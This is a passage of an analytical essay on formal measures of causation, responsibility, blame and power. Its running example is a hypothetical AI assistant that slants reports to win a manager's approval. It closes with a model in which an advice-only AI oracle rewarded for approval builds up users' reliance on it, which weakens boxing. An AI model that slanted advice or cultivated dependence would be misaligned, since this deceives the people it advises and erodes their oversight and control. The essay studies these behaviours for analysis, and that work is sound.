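2. For some division into Z and W, there is another value x′ for X and a setting w for the variables in W that pass two tests. (a) With X = x′ and W = w, the outcome does not happen. (b) With X = x, the outcome does happen, and this stays true if we change only some of the variables in W to their values in w, and if we return any of the variables in Z to the values they actually had.
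3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The setting w is the contingency, and test (a) is the "but for" test under it. Test (b) ensures that the contingency only reveals the influence of X and does not bring about the outcome by some new route. The third condition excludes irrelevant details from the cause. Without it, "Suzy threw her rock and sneezed" would count as a cause.

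Applying this to the rocks requires a model that includes who hit the bottle. If the only variables are Suzy's throw, Billy's throw and the shattering, the two children play identical roles and both throws count as causes. So we add one variable for whether Suzy's rock hits and another for whether Billy's does. Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not hit. In the actual case, both threw, Suzy's rock hit and Billy's did not.

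Suzy's throw meets the first condition, since she threw and the bottle broke. For the second, take the contingency in which Billy does not throw. If Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle survives, which passes test (a). If she does throw, the bottle breaks, and it still breaks when we hold other variables at their actual values, which passes test (b). A single event meets the third condition trivially, so her throw is an actual cause.

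For Billy's throw, the mirror-image contingency is that Suzy does not throw. Test (a) is met as before. But test (b) requires the bottle to break when Billy throws even if we return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value, "no". If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole. No other contingency meets both tests, so Billy's throw is not a cause. People would ordinarily give the same answer for the same reason, that his rock never hit the bottle.

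### What changed between 2001, 2005 and 2015

In the original 2001 version, test (b) changed all the variables in W at once. Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case where this gives the wrong answer. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. We would not say that A's loading caused the death. But in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and survives if A doesn't, so the 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause.

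The 2005 version blocks this by requiring test (b) to hold even when we change only some of the variables in W. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading fails the test.

In 2015 Halpern further restricted the contingencies to those that hold variables at their actual values. Test (b) is then always satisfied, so the definition no longer needs it. Suzy's throw is still a cause, because if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle survives without her throw. Billy's throw and the loading of the unused gun are not causes, because no allowed contingency makes the outcome depend on them.

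The 2015 version also removes an oddity in elections. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. On the earlier versions, the 17 votes for A are causes of A's victory and the two votes for B are not. Now add a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. Under the contingency that eight of A's voters switch to C, A leads C by nine votes to eight, and one of B's supporters could create a tie by also switching to C. On the earlier versions, B's two supporters are therefore causes of A's victory, although they voted against A and nobody voted for C. The 2015 version does not allow this contingency, because those eight people did not vote for C.

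The 2015 version has a drawback when either of two events would have been enough for the outcome, because it counts each event as only part of a cause. In the forest fire, the match and the lightning together are one cause. Similarly, for a willing manager the slanted report is only part of a cause of approval. Halpern thinks this may be an advantage, since it distinguishes fires that needed both sources from fires that needed only one. But the degrees of responsibility described next assume one of the earlier versions, under which the report is a cause in its own right.

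Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", is a rival account from law. An event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough for the outcome and would not have been enough without it. The slanted report passes because it is enough for approval by itself. In his 2014 review, Halpern objects that the test leaves "enough" undefined. Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can act. The poisoning and the drinking seem to be enough for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern finds that this does not help, because she dies whether or not she lives that long. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern gives a formal definition based on the NESS test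 and shows that it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's own examples meet. The disagreement may therefore be more about how fully the test must be spelled out than about the idea behind it.

### Degree of responsibility

An actual cause either exists or does not, but contingencies offer a natural way to add degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count how many variables have to take values other than their actual ones before the outcome depends on the action. If the smallest such number is k, the action's degree of responsibility is

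1/(k + 1),

and it is 0 if the action is not a cause.

If a candidate wins 11–0, five of the other voters must change sides before changing any one winning vote would change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility for the win is 1/6. At 6–5, changing any one winning vote would change the result, so each winning voter's degree is 1. At 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

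When the report in the advice case is slanted and the manager is unwilling, approval depends on the report without any other changes, so the report's degree of responsibility is 1. If the manager is willing, approval depends on the report only after we change the manager's inclination from 1 to 0. This is one change, so the report's degree is 1/2. The inclination's degree is also 1/2.

These figures assume that the inclination is a variable in the model. If the modeller treats it as a fixed background factor, we aren't allowed to change it, and the report to a willing manager has degree 0. Adding detail to a model can also change the degree. Suzy has degree 1/2 in the simple model of the rocks but degree 1 in the detailed model, where we can show her influence without changing Billy's throw or his miss. Chockler and Halpern note that this means imagining a world in which Suzy doesn't throw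 and Billy misses despite his perfect aim. If we reject that world as unreasonable, her degree returns to 1/2.

Halpern cites experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which participants assigned responsibility in roughly this way. Later work by the same pair with Ro'i Zultan suggests that people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation where the act matters.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes how engineers also use the measure in model checking, which tests whether a hardware or software design meets a written specification. Suppose the specification requires the system to eventually grant every request, and the design grants one request three times. No single grant is necessary, but each has degree of responsibility 1/3. Chockler and Halpern interpret this as a measure of fault tolerance, because the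 design would still meet the specification if any two of the grants failed. Finding only the causes above some threshold is manageable, but exact computation is feasible only for very small systems, which may make it hard to apply the measure to a long record of an AI agent's actions.

### Blame, and what the agent knew

Responsibility assumes that we know all the relevant facts, including ones the agent did not know. A doctor whose drug kills a patient may have degree of responsibility 1 for the death even if nobody could have foreseen the reaction. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, using the probabilities the agent had before acting. If Pr(s) is the probability of situation s and r(s) is the action's degree of responsibility once the agent has acted in s, then

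blame = the sum over all situations s of Pr(s) × r(s).

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. After they all shoot, the marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. If the marksman with the bullet had been certain that his rifle held a blank, he would have responsibility 1 and blame 0. These values are reversed for a marksman who fired a blank but was certain that he had the bullet.

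The probabilities used to compute blame need not be the agent's own. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and compute blame from what the doctor would then have known. For an AI assistant, using probabilities other than its own seems unavoidable, since it may be unclear what the assistant believed, or whether "believed" is the right word. It is at least possible to establish what the developers could have known from testing.

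The advice case exposes a difficulty in the definition. Before writing, the assistant knows only that the manager is willing with probability 0.4. The formula gives a blame of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.8. But Chockler and Halpern write in their introduction that we should ignore situations in which the outcome was already true, and their procedure for computing blame excludes them. If we take a neutral report as the state before the act, a willing manager approves anyway, so that situation is excluded and the blame is 0.6.

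This stricter rule lowers the number and also makes blame simply the probability that the act makes the difference. In every situation it keeps, the outcome is false without the act. If the act then makes it true, the outcome depends on the act directly and responsibility is 1, so fractions such as 1/2 never enter the sum. For an agent unsure about a single vote, counting changes would therefore serve no purpose.

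Chockler and Halpern's own worked example does not follow the strict rule. Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws:

- Billy has already broken the bottle, so her responsibility will be 0.
- The two rocks will hit together, and it will be 1/2.
- Hers will hit first, and it will be 1.
- Billy does not throw, and it will again be 1.

Her blame is therefore 5/8. In the second and third situations the bottle would have broken without her, so the strict rule would exclude both and leave 1/4. The example excludes only situations in which the bottle was already broken when she threw. On that reading, the right figure in the advice case is 0.8 if the manager has not yet decided, and 0.6 if willing managers had signed the approval before the report arrived.

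### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take a different route that avoids actual causes altogether. They compare the action a with each alternative a′ by asking how much more likely a made the outcome:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if the agent does a) − P(outcome if the agent does a′)).

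In the advice case this is again 0.6. The measure is almost Dahl's M, but it uses interventions instead of conditional probabilities and sets negative values to zero. The father whose son goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn has degree 0 of blameworthiness for the son's staying at home and degree 1 for his going out. This seems a more sensible way to describe a perverse influence than a negative amount of power.

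They then reduce the figure if acting otherwise would have been costly. If Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, doing nothing made Tom's death certain instead of avoidable, but we don't usually blame Bob. Let c(a) and c(a′) be the expected costs of the two actions, and let N be a number larger than any of these costs. The blameworthiness of a relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N,

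and the degree of blameworthiness is the largest value this takes over all the alternatives. When the costs are equal the fraction is 1, and the assistant's blameworthiness is 0.6. Suppose instead that a neutral report costs 3 units of effort and a slanted one costs 1. With N = 10 the fraction is 0.8 and blameworthiness falls to 0.48, while with N = 4 it falls to 0.3. The choice of N expresses how far we let cost count as an excuse, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that it is partly subjective.

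The measure applies to one outcome at a time. In one of their cases, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Five will die even if the agent pulls a lever, but pulling it cuts the sixth person's risk of death to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring the cost of pulling the lever, 0.8 for the sixth. In their account, whether the agent intended an outcome is a separate question.

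The table sets the measures side by side for a slanted report.

| Measure | Manager known to be unwilling | Manager known to be willing | Inclination unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, given the facts | 1 | 1/2 | 1 or 1/2, depending on the manager |
| Blame, by the formula | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Blame, by the strict rule | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Blameworthiness, at equal cost | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Only responsibility is fully backward-looking. We calculate blame and blameworthiness from the probabilities before the act, whether or not the result then occurs. In the earlier example where a colleague's note might cancel the slant, the report's effect fell to 0.3, so slanting has a blameworthiness of 0.3 for approval. If the note arrives and the manager rejects the proposal, blameworthiness is still 0.3, but responsibility for approval is 0 because there was no approval.

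How much we blame someone can change a good deal once we know what happened. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent, where a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, spraying adds 10 percentage points to the risk, an expected cost of $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spray caused it is one in three, so the expected damage is $100. Both figures are reasonable, but they suit different questions. We presumably want the first kind when we ask whether an assistant should have sent the report, and the second when we ask how far the assistant steered a particular manager.

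### Several agents, together and in turn

Each member of a group can be highly responsible for an outcome but have low blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of fishermen who all overfish, causing the fish stock to collapse. Each expected the others to overfish anyway and could have changed little by holding back. Each fisherman's blameworthiness is therefore small, possibly much less than an equal share.

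Adding a second assistant to the advice case illustrates the problem. Suppose one slanted report is enough for approval, both assistants slant their reports, and each is certain that the other will. Neither could have changed the result alone, so each has a blameworthiness of 0. If each had thought the other had a 10 per cent chance of sending a neutral report, each would have a blameworthiness of 0.06. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent that can choose a joint action. Together the assistants could have sent two neutral reports and lowered the approval rate from 1 to 0.4, so the pair has a blameworthiness of 0.6.

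How to divide the 0.6 between the members is less clear. They suggest using degrees of responsibility, which were designed for outcomes with many contributors. Each assistant has degree 1/2 with an unwilling manager. With a willing one, the degree is 1/3, because the other report and the inclination must both change before the assistant's own report would make a difference. Both assistants therefore bear some responsibility for the outcome, but these degrees do not by themselves determine how to split the 0.6.

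The Shapley value would do so. It is the average of what a member adds on joining the group, taken over every order in which the members could join. The first assistant to switch to neutral reports adds nothing and the second adds 0.6, so each gets 0.3. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition of responsibility along these lines, because the existing measure gives degree 1 both to the only voter in a 1–0 election and to each winning voter in a 100–99 election. The Shapley value would give each of those hundred winning voters 1/100 if they share the whole outcome equally.

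Treating the pair as one agent is reasonable if they could have coordinated. Two assistants from different companies, with no way to communicate, could not have chosen a joint action. It seems wrong to judge them against an alternative that neither could have brought about, though their developers may have had an alternative.

When agents act in turn, responsibility is hard to measure mainly because later agents react to earlier ones. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first being a cause of the third. Suppose one dose of a medicine cures Billy and two would kill him. A doctor treats him on Monday, so the Tuesday doctor does not. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's inaction, and that inaction is a cause of Billy's being alive. But Monday's treatment is not a cause of his being alive, because without it the Tuesday doctor would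 have treated him and he would still have lived. For the same reason, an assistant's report can cause a manager's decision, and that decision can cause a result, without the report being a cause of the result. Responsibility for a person's action therefore has to be calculated separately from responsibility for the action's results.

An agent can also earn credit for solving a problem it created. A bodyguard puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The employer survives. Under all three versions of the definition, the antidote is a cause of his survival, because if we hold the poison fixed, he would have died without it. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote, and holding a later agent's action fixed ignores the earlier agent's part in provoking it.

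The law often treats a deliberate act by a later person as breaking the chain of causation. In an example from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, A throws a lighted cigarette near a forest, and as the fire is dying out B deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré regard only B as the cause of the forest burning down. For Chockler and Halpern, whether A is a cause depends on what B would have done without A's fire. A is not a cause if B would have started a fire anyway, but is a cause if B acted only because he saw A's fire. In the second case they put A's degree of responsibility at 1/2, though their own definition seems to give 1, since without the cigarette there would have been no fire.

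The legal rule is poorly suited to influence over people. An assistant that persuades a manager acts through the manager's deliberate decision. If such decisions break the causal chain, the rule would clear the assistant of responsibility for any outcome it brings about by persuasion. The model avoids this because it treats the manager's decision as another variable that depends on the report.

### Degrees that do not add up

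One objection to degrees of responsibility is that they are not shares, since they need not sum to 1. They total 11/6 for the eleven voters in the 11–0 election and 6 for the six voters on the winning side in the 6–5 election. Chockler and Halpern accept this and remark that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Each degree measures how close the outcome came to depending on one act, and several acts can be critical at once.

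The law sometimes has its own reasons not to divide responsibility. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it, each has degree of responsibility 1/2. But under the American rule of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. However, someone comparing an assistant's influence with a manager's own part in a decision probably wants shares, which degrees of responsibility don't provide.

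Counting changes is also crude, as Halpern admits in his review when he calls the definition naive. In one of his examples, two voters, with blocks of eight and three votes, both back the winner, and each can split their block between candidates. The first voter has degree 1 and the second has degree 1/2, because one change to the first voter's block, such as a 4–4 split, makes the three votes decisive. The second voter's degree would still be 1/2 if the first had a thousand votes and the second had only one.

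Halpern considers several repairs. The degree could fall faster, as 1/2^k instead of 1/(k + 1). It could depend on how many different changes make the act critical. Three of the eight possible changes to the larger block do so, which gives the smaller voter 3/8. Or the modeller could attach weights to the variables. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would make it collapse, weighting by pounds gives them degrees of 0.9 and 0.1. (In Chockler and Halpern's version the porch can hold 999 pounds, so both loads are necessary and each person should have degree 1, not the 1/2 they state.) None of these repairs is clearly right for all cases, and weights in particular need a justification from outside the model. It is hard to see how to weight a manager's inclination relative to a direct report's.

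### When doing nothing counts as a cause

The most serious objection concerns omissions. If a doctor forgets to treat Billy and he stays ill, the omission is a cause of his illness, which seems right. But suppose any of the hospital's hundred doctors could have treated him. If the model has a variable for each of them, each doctor's failure to treat Billy is also a cause.

The same thing happens with advice. Suppose a hundred colleagues could each have sent the manager a note that cancelled the report's slant, and none did. If the manager was unwilling, any one of these notes would have prevented the approval. Each colleague's silence therefore has degree of responsibility 1, the same as the assistant's slanted report, so the measure is not much use for deciding who influenced the manager.

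One reply is to leave the other doctors and the colleagues out of the model and treat their inaction as background. This works, but only because the modeller has already decided whose inaction matters. The other reply is to add information about what is normal. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank possible worlds by how normal they are, and accept a contingency as evidence of causation only if the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one. Doctors typically treat the patients assigned to them and no others. A world in which Billy's own doctor treats him is therefore more normal than the actual one, while a world in which an unassigned doctor treats him is less normal, so only his own doctor's omission remains a cause.

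Something like this seems necessary for acts as well as omissions. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. On the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a cause of survival because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The equations are the same as in the forest fire example, with survival replacing the fire, the antidote replacing the match, and the lack of poison replacing the lightning. Any definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the antidote and the match alike, although most people would call only the match a cause. Even on the 2015 version, the antidote is part of a cause, as the match is.

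Halpern acknowledges that a modeller can now remove almost any cause by choosing a convenient ranking. He answers that psychologists have found regularities in what people consider normal, which depends partly on how often something happens, whether it is morally acceptable and whether it follows an agreed convention. Legal standards can also settle what counts as normal, as when a regulation specifies how strong a seat belt must be.

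These sources of normality may conflict for an AI assistant. If the assistant slants every report, slanted reports are normal by frequency. A ranking based on frequency alone would then rule out the comparison with a neutral report, and the slant would no longer count as a cause of approval. An assistant would therefore be easier to clear of responsibility if it misled its managers more consistently. A ranking based on what an honest adviser ought to write avoids this result, but it makes the measure depend on a prior judgement about how the assistant should behave.

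## The view that power is a capacity, with or without motive or exercise

A ruler who never gives an order can still be the most powerful person in the country. If his officials guess what he would like and do it, he takes no action to which a responsibility measure could apply. If they would behave the same way whatever he did, he also has no instrumental control incentive on their behaviour. On the view that power is a capacity, he has power because his officials would act differently if he wanted something else.

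The political theorist Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, describes a mafia godfather in this position. His henchmen know his objectives, and when a police officer starts to build a case against him, they kill the officer without telling him anything. A mafioso who has to bribe his men and check their work would envy him. Abizadeh gives three versions of the case, which differ in why the men obey. In the first, they fear the godfather's revenge. In the second, he is a figurehead who could not punish anyone, but the gang needs him to coordinate its actions and would collapse without him. In the third, he is old and bedridden, the rival gangs are gone, and his men can't imagine a life without serving him. In every version, what the men do depends on what he wants, although he does nothing.

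Nagel's definition already covers the godfather, because it defines power in terms of preferences instead of actions. A structural causal model with variables only for actions would not capture his power, so it also needs a variable for what he wants.

### Morriss and Goldman on ability

Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, second edition 2002) defends the view that power is an ability. Someone can have power without using it, just as a fluent speaker of Welsh keeps the ability to speak it while silent. Morriss calls equating power with its use the exercise fallacy. Anyone who commits this fallacy will look for power in a record of past decisions, and so will find none in the godfather's case.

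Causing something is not enough for power either. Abizadeh borrows Morriss's case of a man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed. The robbery would not have happened if he had kept the wallet in his pocket, so his degree of responsibility for it is 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. But nobody would say he exercised power over the thief. An undercover police officer who displayed a wallet to provoke the same theft would be exercising power, because the officer wanted the theft.

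Morriss also asks why anyone wants to know who has power, and Abizadeh summarises his answer as three purposes:

- The practical purpose is to work out how to get what we want, which includes knowing whom we need to persuade.
- The moral purpose is to decide who is responsible and whom to blame.
- The evaluative purpose is to judge a society or institution by how it distributes power.

An assistant's record may be enough for the moral purpose. But a company deciding whether to let one assistant advise all its managers has a practical purpose, and perhaps an evaluative one, so it needs to know what the assistant could do in situations that have not come up yet.

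Alvin Goldman's *Toward a Social Theory of Power* (1972) suggests defining the ability precisely by what A would get if A wanted it. The test has to cover more than A's actual wants. Abizadeh gives the example of a reliable public water system. He wants clean water and always gets it, but if he wanted kombucha, the pipes would still supply water. He therefore benefits from the system without having power over what it delivers. Goldman required power to work through A's own actions. Abizadeh drops this requirement, so he can count the godfather who stays silent as having power.

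In another case Abizadeh adapts from Goldman, a farmer has a machine that can make it rain on a dry day but cannot stop natural rain. She needs rain today and will use the machine if necessary, but it rains naturally. Abizadeh argues that she has still exercised power, because she ensured that it would rain, although she did not cause the rain. The example separates two capacities that usually go together. The farmer can guarantee rain every day, but if it rains naturally on 40 per cent of days, she can raise the probability of rain by only 0.6, the same amount by which a slanted report raises the probability of approval. Any measure of capacity has to specify whether it measures what an agent can guarantee or how much difference the agent can make.

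### Power and luck

The godfather might seem merely lucky to have such devoted men. *The Uses of 'Power'* (1988), Brian Barry's review of Morriss's book, distinguishes people who do well by exercising power from those who benefit passively from what others do. Keith Dowding calls this passive benefit "systematic luck" when it comes from a person's place in society.

Abizadeh replies that mere benefits do not depend on the beneficiary's preferences. You are lucky if a neighbour happens to splash water on your dry garden, but you have power if she waters it to win your favour and would have stopped had you preferred it dry. This reply works well for the godfather. One objection, which Abizadeh traces to Dowding, is that the godfather relies on a reputation he earned by past violence. But those past actions only explain how he came to have his present power, and some agents never needed to earn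 a reputation. A government may keep taxes low because it knows that any large corporation would leave if they rose, even if it has never seen this particular corporation leave anywhere.

The reply is less convincing in Abizadeh's case of a small business owner who cannot move. The government sets taxes to keep hundreds of other small businesses from moving away. When they want low taxes, so does he, and when they come to want better schools and the taxes to pay for them, he wants those too. Abizadeh counts this as power because the outcome varies with the owner's preferences.

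We get a different answer if we intervene. If we change this one owner's preference and leave everyone else's alone, taxes stay where they were. His preferences and the tax rate are correlated only because both depend on the same economic conditions, so he resembles the senator who always votes with the majority. Dowding's description, systematic luck, seems right here. The owners who can move do have power as a group, and someone evaluating the society might care more about that than about how to classify the immobile owner. In *power and luck* (2012), Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund make the related argument that the rational-choice approach, which analyses society as interactions among strategic individuals, closes off questions about power that a wider approach would leave open.

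### Whether ascribing power assigns responsibility

Lukes tied power to identifiable agents for a different reason. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he argued that we locate power to assign responsibility for the consequences of what particular agents do or fail to do. William Connolly made a similar claim in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974). He held that people who admit to having power over others accept some responsibility for what happens to those others, and owe them a justification for the limits they impose.

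This would explain why powerful people often deny being powerful. It also explains why we don't ordinarily say a storm has power over a town in the sense that a landlord has power over his tenants. If a bad outcome was unavoidable, Lukes would attribute it to structure, and nobody would have had power over it.

Morriss answers that we hold people responsible for what they did or failed to do, and power is neither an act nor an omission. Power matters to responsibility mostly because lacking it is an excuse. Someone who shows that they could not have prevented a harm is not to blame for it, but it doesn't follow that everyone who could have caused or prevented it is. Barry's distinction supports the same conclusion, since a passive beneficiary may have gained a great deal from a harm without doing anything to bring it about.

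The best counterexample to the view that ascribing power to someone means blaming them is probably one that Abizadeh uses for another purpose. Victorian law gave John Stuart Mill extensive power over his wife. He deplored this power but could not give it up unless the law changed. If ascribing power to Mill meant blaming him, we would have to blame a man who opposed the arrangement or deny that he had the power. Both seem wrong. We can say that he had the power and criticise the law that gave it to him, which is Morriss's evaluative purpose.

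In the 2005 edition of his book, Lukes accepted that he had confused power with its exercise, and he now treats power as a capacity. Morriss (2006), in *Steven Lukes on the Concept of Power*, argues that this admission undermines the rest of Lukes's case. He suggests that Lukes could save his case by recognising that his subject was never power.

Power and responsibility are still linked, but more weakly. In *on power and responsibility* (2006), the political theorist Clarissa Hayward argues that people whose actions helped produce a relation of domination have a duty to understand and change it, even if nobody is morally responsible for creating it. She and Lukes still disagree about how far to blame individuals for social structures, but in their later exchange, *nobody to shoot* (2012), they agree that several forms of responsibility are relevant. Abizadeh also thinks different kinds of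 power call for different responses. He thinks people may resent the godfather for his preferences, because these depend on the godfather's own judgements, but that coercive state punishment may be inappropriate where the godfather made no choice.

Morriss seems right about what it means to have power. His view also allows software to have power over people. If such power required moral responsibility, we would face the awkward result that an assistant that cannot be morally responsible has no power over a manager, even if it completely determines the manager's decisions. On the capacity view, we can first establish what the assistant can do and then decide which people should answer for it.

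### Shaping what people want

The most influential part of Lukes's book is his account of three dimensions of power. The first is getting one's way in an open disagreement. The second, from the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, is keeping an issue off the agenda so that it is never decided. Lukes added the third, shaping what people want so that they don't object. According to the summary of the book in *Lukes on power* (2010), Lukes thought that important sources of power in modern society involve no coercion.

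Goldman's test of power is better than checking only whether people get what they want, because it also covers wants they don't have. Suppose a company discourages its employees from wanting promotion until none of them apply. With no rejected applications or complaints to study, a researcher who considers only actual wants will conclude that the employees are doing well. Under Goldman's test, they lack power over promotions if an employee who did want promotion would be refused it, even though all of them are content.

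This still leaves open whether the company produced the contentment. To settle that, we need to know what the employees would have wanted without the company's influence, just as we would need to know what a recommender system's users originally thought. The employees' case may be even harder, because someone has to decide which influences to remove. Everyone's preferences come partly from other people, and removing all of that influence would leave very little to compare with.

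Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, accepts that people can acquiesce in their own domination and explains this using the intentional stance, which means predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to someone. People do not always know their own reasons best, so an observer may explain their acquiescence in terms they would not recognise. Dowding also distinguishes people who dominate knowingly from those who do so unknowingly, and holds that the two cases differ morally. Both have the capacity to dominate, which is another reason not to infer blame directly from power.

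### Voting power before and after the vote

Elections allow a numerical comparison of capacity with responsibility. Suppose eleven voters decide by majority rule, and each votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. A voter is decisive if changing that one vote would change the result, which is true only when the other ten split 5–5. This happens in 252 of the 1,024 ways those ten can vote, so the probability of being decisive is about 0.25. This probability is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voting power. It describes the voter's position before the election and does not depend on the eventual result.

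Degrees of responsibility depend on the result, but we can average them over all the equally likely ways the other ten might vote.

| How the voter's side does | Number of ways | The voter's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 6–5 | 252 | 1 |
| Wins 7–4 | 210 | 1/2 |
| Wins 8–3 | 120 | 1/3 |
| Wins 9–2 | 45 | 1/4 |
| Wins 10–1 | 10 | 1/5 |
| Wins 11–0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Loses | 386 | 0 |

The average is about 0.40. It exceeds 0.25 because the voter gets some credit for victories that would have happened anyway. The expected degree of responsibility is therefore a different quantity from the chance of changing the result, even when we calculate both before anyone votes.

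Abizadeh thinks the lower figure misses some of the voter's power. His blog post *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?* describes a vote in which a proposal passes only if Party 1 and at least one of two other parties vote yes. If all three vote no, none of them could have changed the result alone. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure therefore adds nothing to their scores for this case, although their votes plainly defeated the proposal. The votes are like the match and the lightning in the forest fire.

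Abizadeh's alternative is a recursive measure, which averages a voter's degree of causal efficacy over the possible votes. Abizadeh and Vetta (2024), in *A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates*, interpret it as a voter's expected probability of being decisive in a random walk that starts from a possible vote. From an 11–0 vote, for example, the walk removes surplus winning votes one at a time, at random, until six remain. Those six voters are all decisive, and each voter has a 6/11 chance of being among them. From a 7–4 vote, each winner's chance is 6/7. Every walk ends with six decisive voters, so the average over all votes is 6/11, or about 0.55, for each of the eleven.

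The figures 0.25, 0.40 and 0.55 all describe the same voter under the same rule. The first best matches Dahl's comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The other two include outcomes that the voter helped to produce but could not have changed. Abizadeh regards helping to produce such outcomes as real power held with others. That is a reasonable view of a group, but it makes it harder to say what any one member can do.

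One argument for the recursive measure is that it satisfies general requirements for measuring voting power. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022), also by Abizadeh and Vetta, proposes five requirements for how a measure should treat blockers, voters who can prevent an outcome on their own. The recursive measure meets all five, while the Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails four and the Shapley–Shubik index fails two. This supports the recursive measure for anyone who accepts the requirements, but it doesn't settle whether being one of several sufficient causes is a form of power.

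All of these calculations assume that voters don't influence one another, so they measure power over the result and not over people. Bovens and Beisbart (2011), in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models*, remove that assumption. They calculate the probability that the result would have been different if a voter had voted differently, including through the effect on other voters. Suppose there are three voters, B always copies A, and C votes independently. If A changes her vote, B follows and the result changes every time, so A's power is 1. C can never change the result, because A and B always agree. If all three voted independently and were equally likely to vote either way, each would have a power of 1/2. A's additional power comes from her influence over B.

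### Power lost to an adviser

B might copy A because A has usually been right. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models how this kind of reliance can grow when A is an "oracle", an AI system that can only give advice. Boxing, the idea of making AI safe by restricting it in this way, depends on people being free to ignore its advice. Oberman's example is a driver who starts by checking an assistant's directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the route alone.

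In each round of the model, the person follows the oracle's message with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how much the message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The oracle chooses the messages, so it partly controls how much influence it will have later.

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

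1. It should not depend on a probability distribution over possible goals. Some earlier theorems about AI systems seeking power averaged over many goals, and critics objected that the choice of distribution was doing the work.
2. It should measure steering and not luck. A person who will be rich whatever they do does not have more power for that reason.
3. It should be zero when the oracle's messages have no effect, and equal the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
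4. It should allow a subtraction that yields a single number for how much the person has lost.

He then defines power differently for the two sides. The person's power is what they can guarantee. For a goal u and a situation x, this is

W(u, x, ε) = the maximum over the person's policies of the minimum over the oracle's messages of the expected value of u.

The person's power is the collection of these values, one for each possible goal. To get the single number in the fourth condition, Oberman uses the goal the person had at the start. The oracle's power is the furthest it could move the person's future states and actions from what they would have been without it. He measures this by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions, and discounts later rounds. He presents this as a formal version of Dahl's definition, with the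 person's default behaviour as what they would otherwise have done.

A first result is that more reliance on the oracle never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever the goal, and never reduces what the oracle can do. An oracle with more influence can imitate one with less by using the extra influence to recommend whatever the person was going to do anyway. This requires that the oracle can recommend any available action. If it could only recommend B but wanted the person to do A, more reliance would make it less able to bring about A.

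The main theorem about incentives explains when an oracle rewarded for approval will build reliance. A message that encourages reliance costs c in immediate approval, and each unit of reliance adds α to approval in every later round. Let γ be how much the oracle values the next round relative to this one. If reliance starts at zero and does not fade, the first such message costs c and brings in αη in every later round, which is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. It therefore pays only if

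γ > c / (αη + c).

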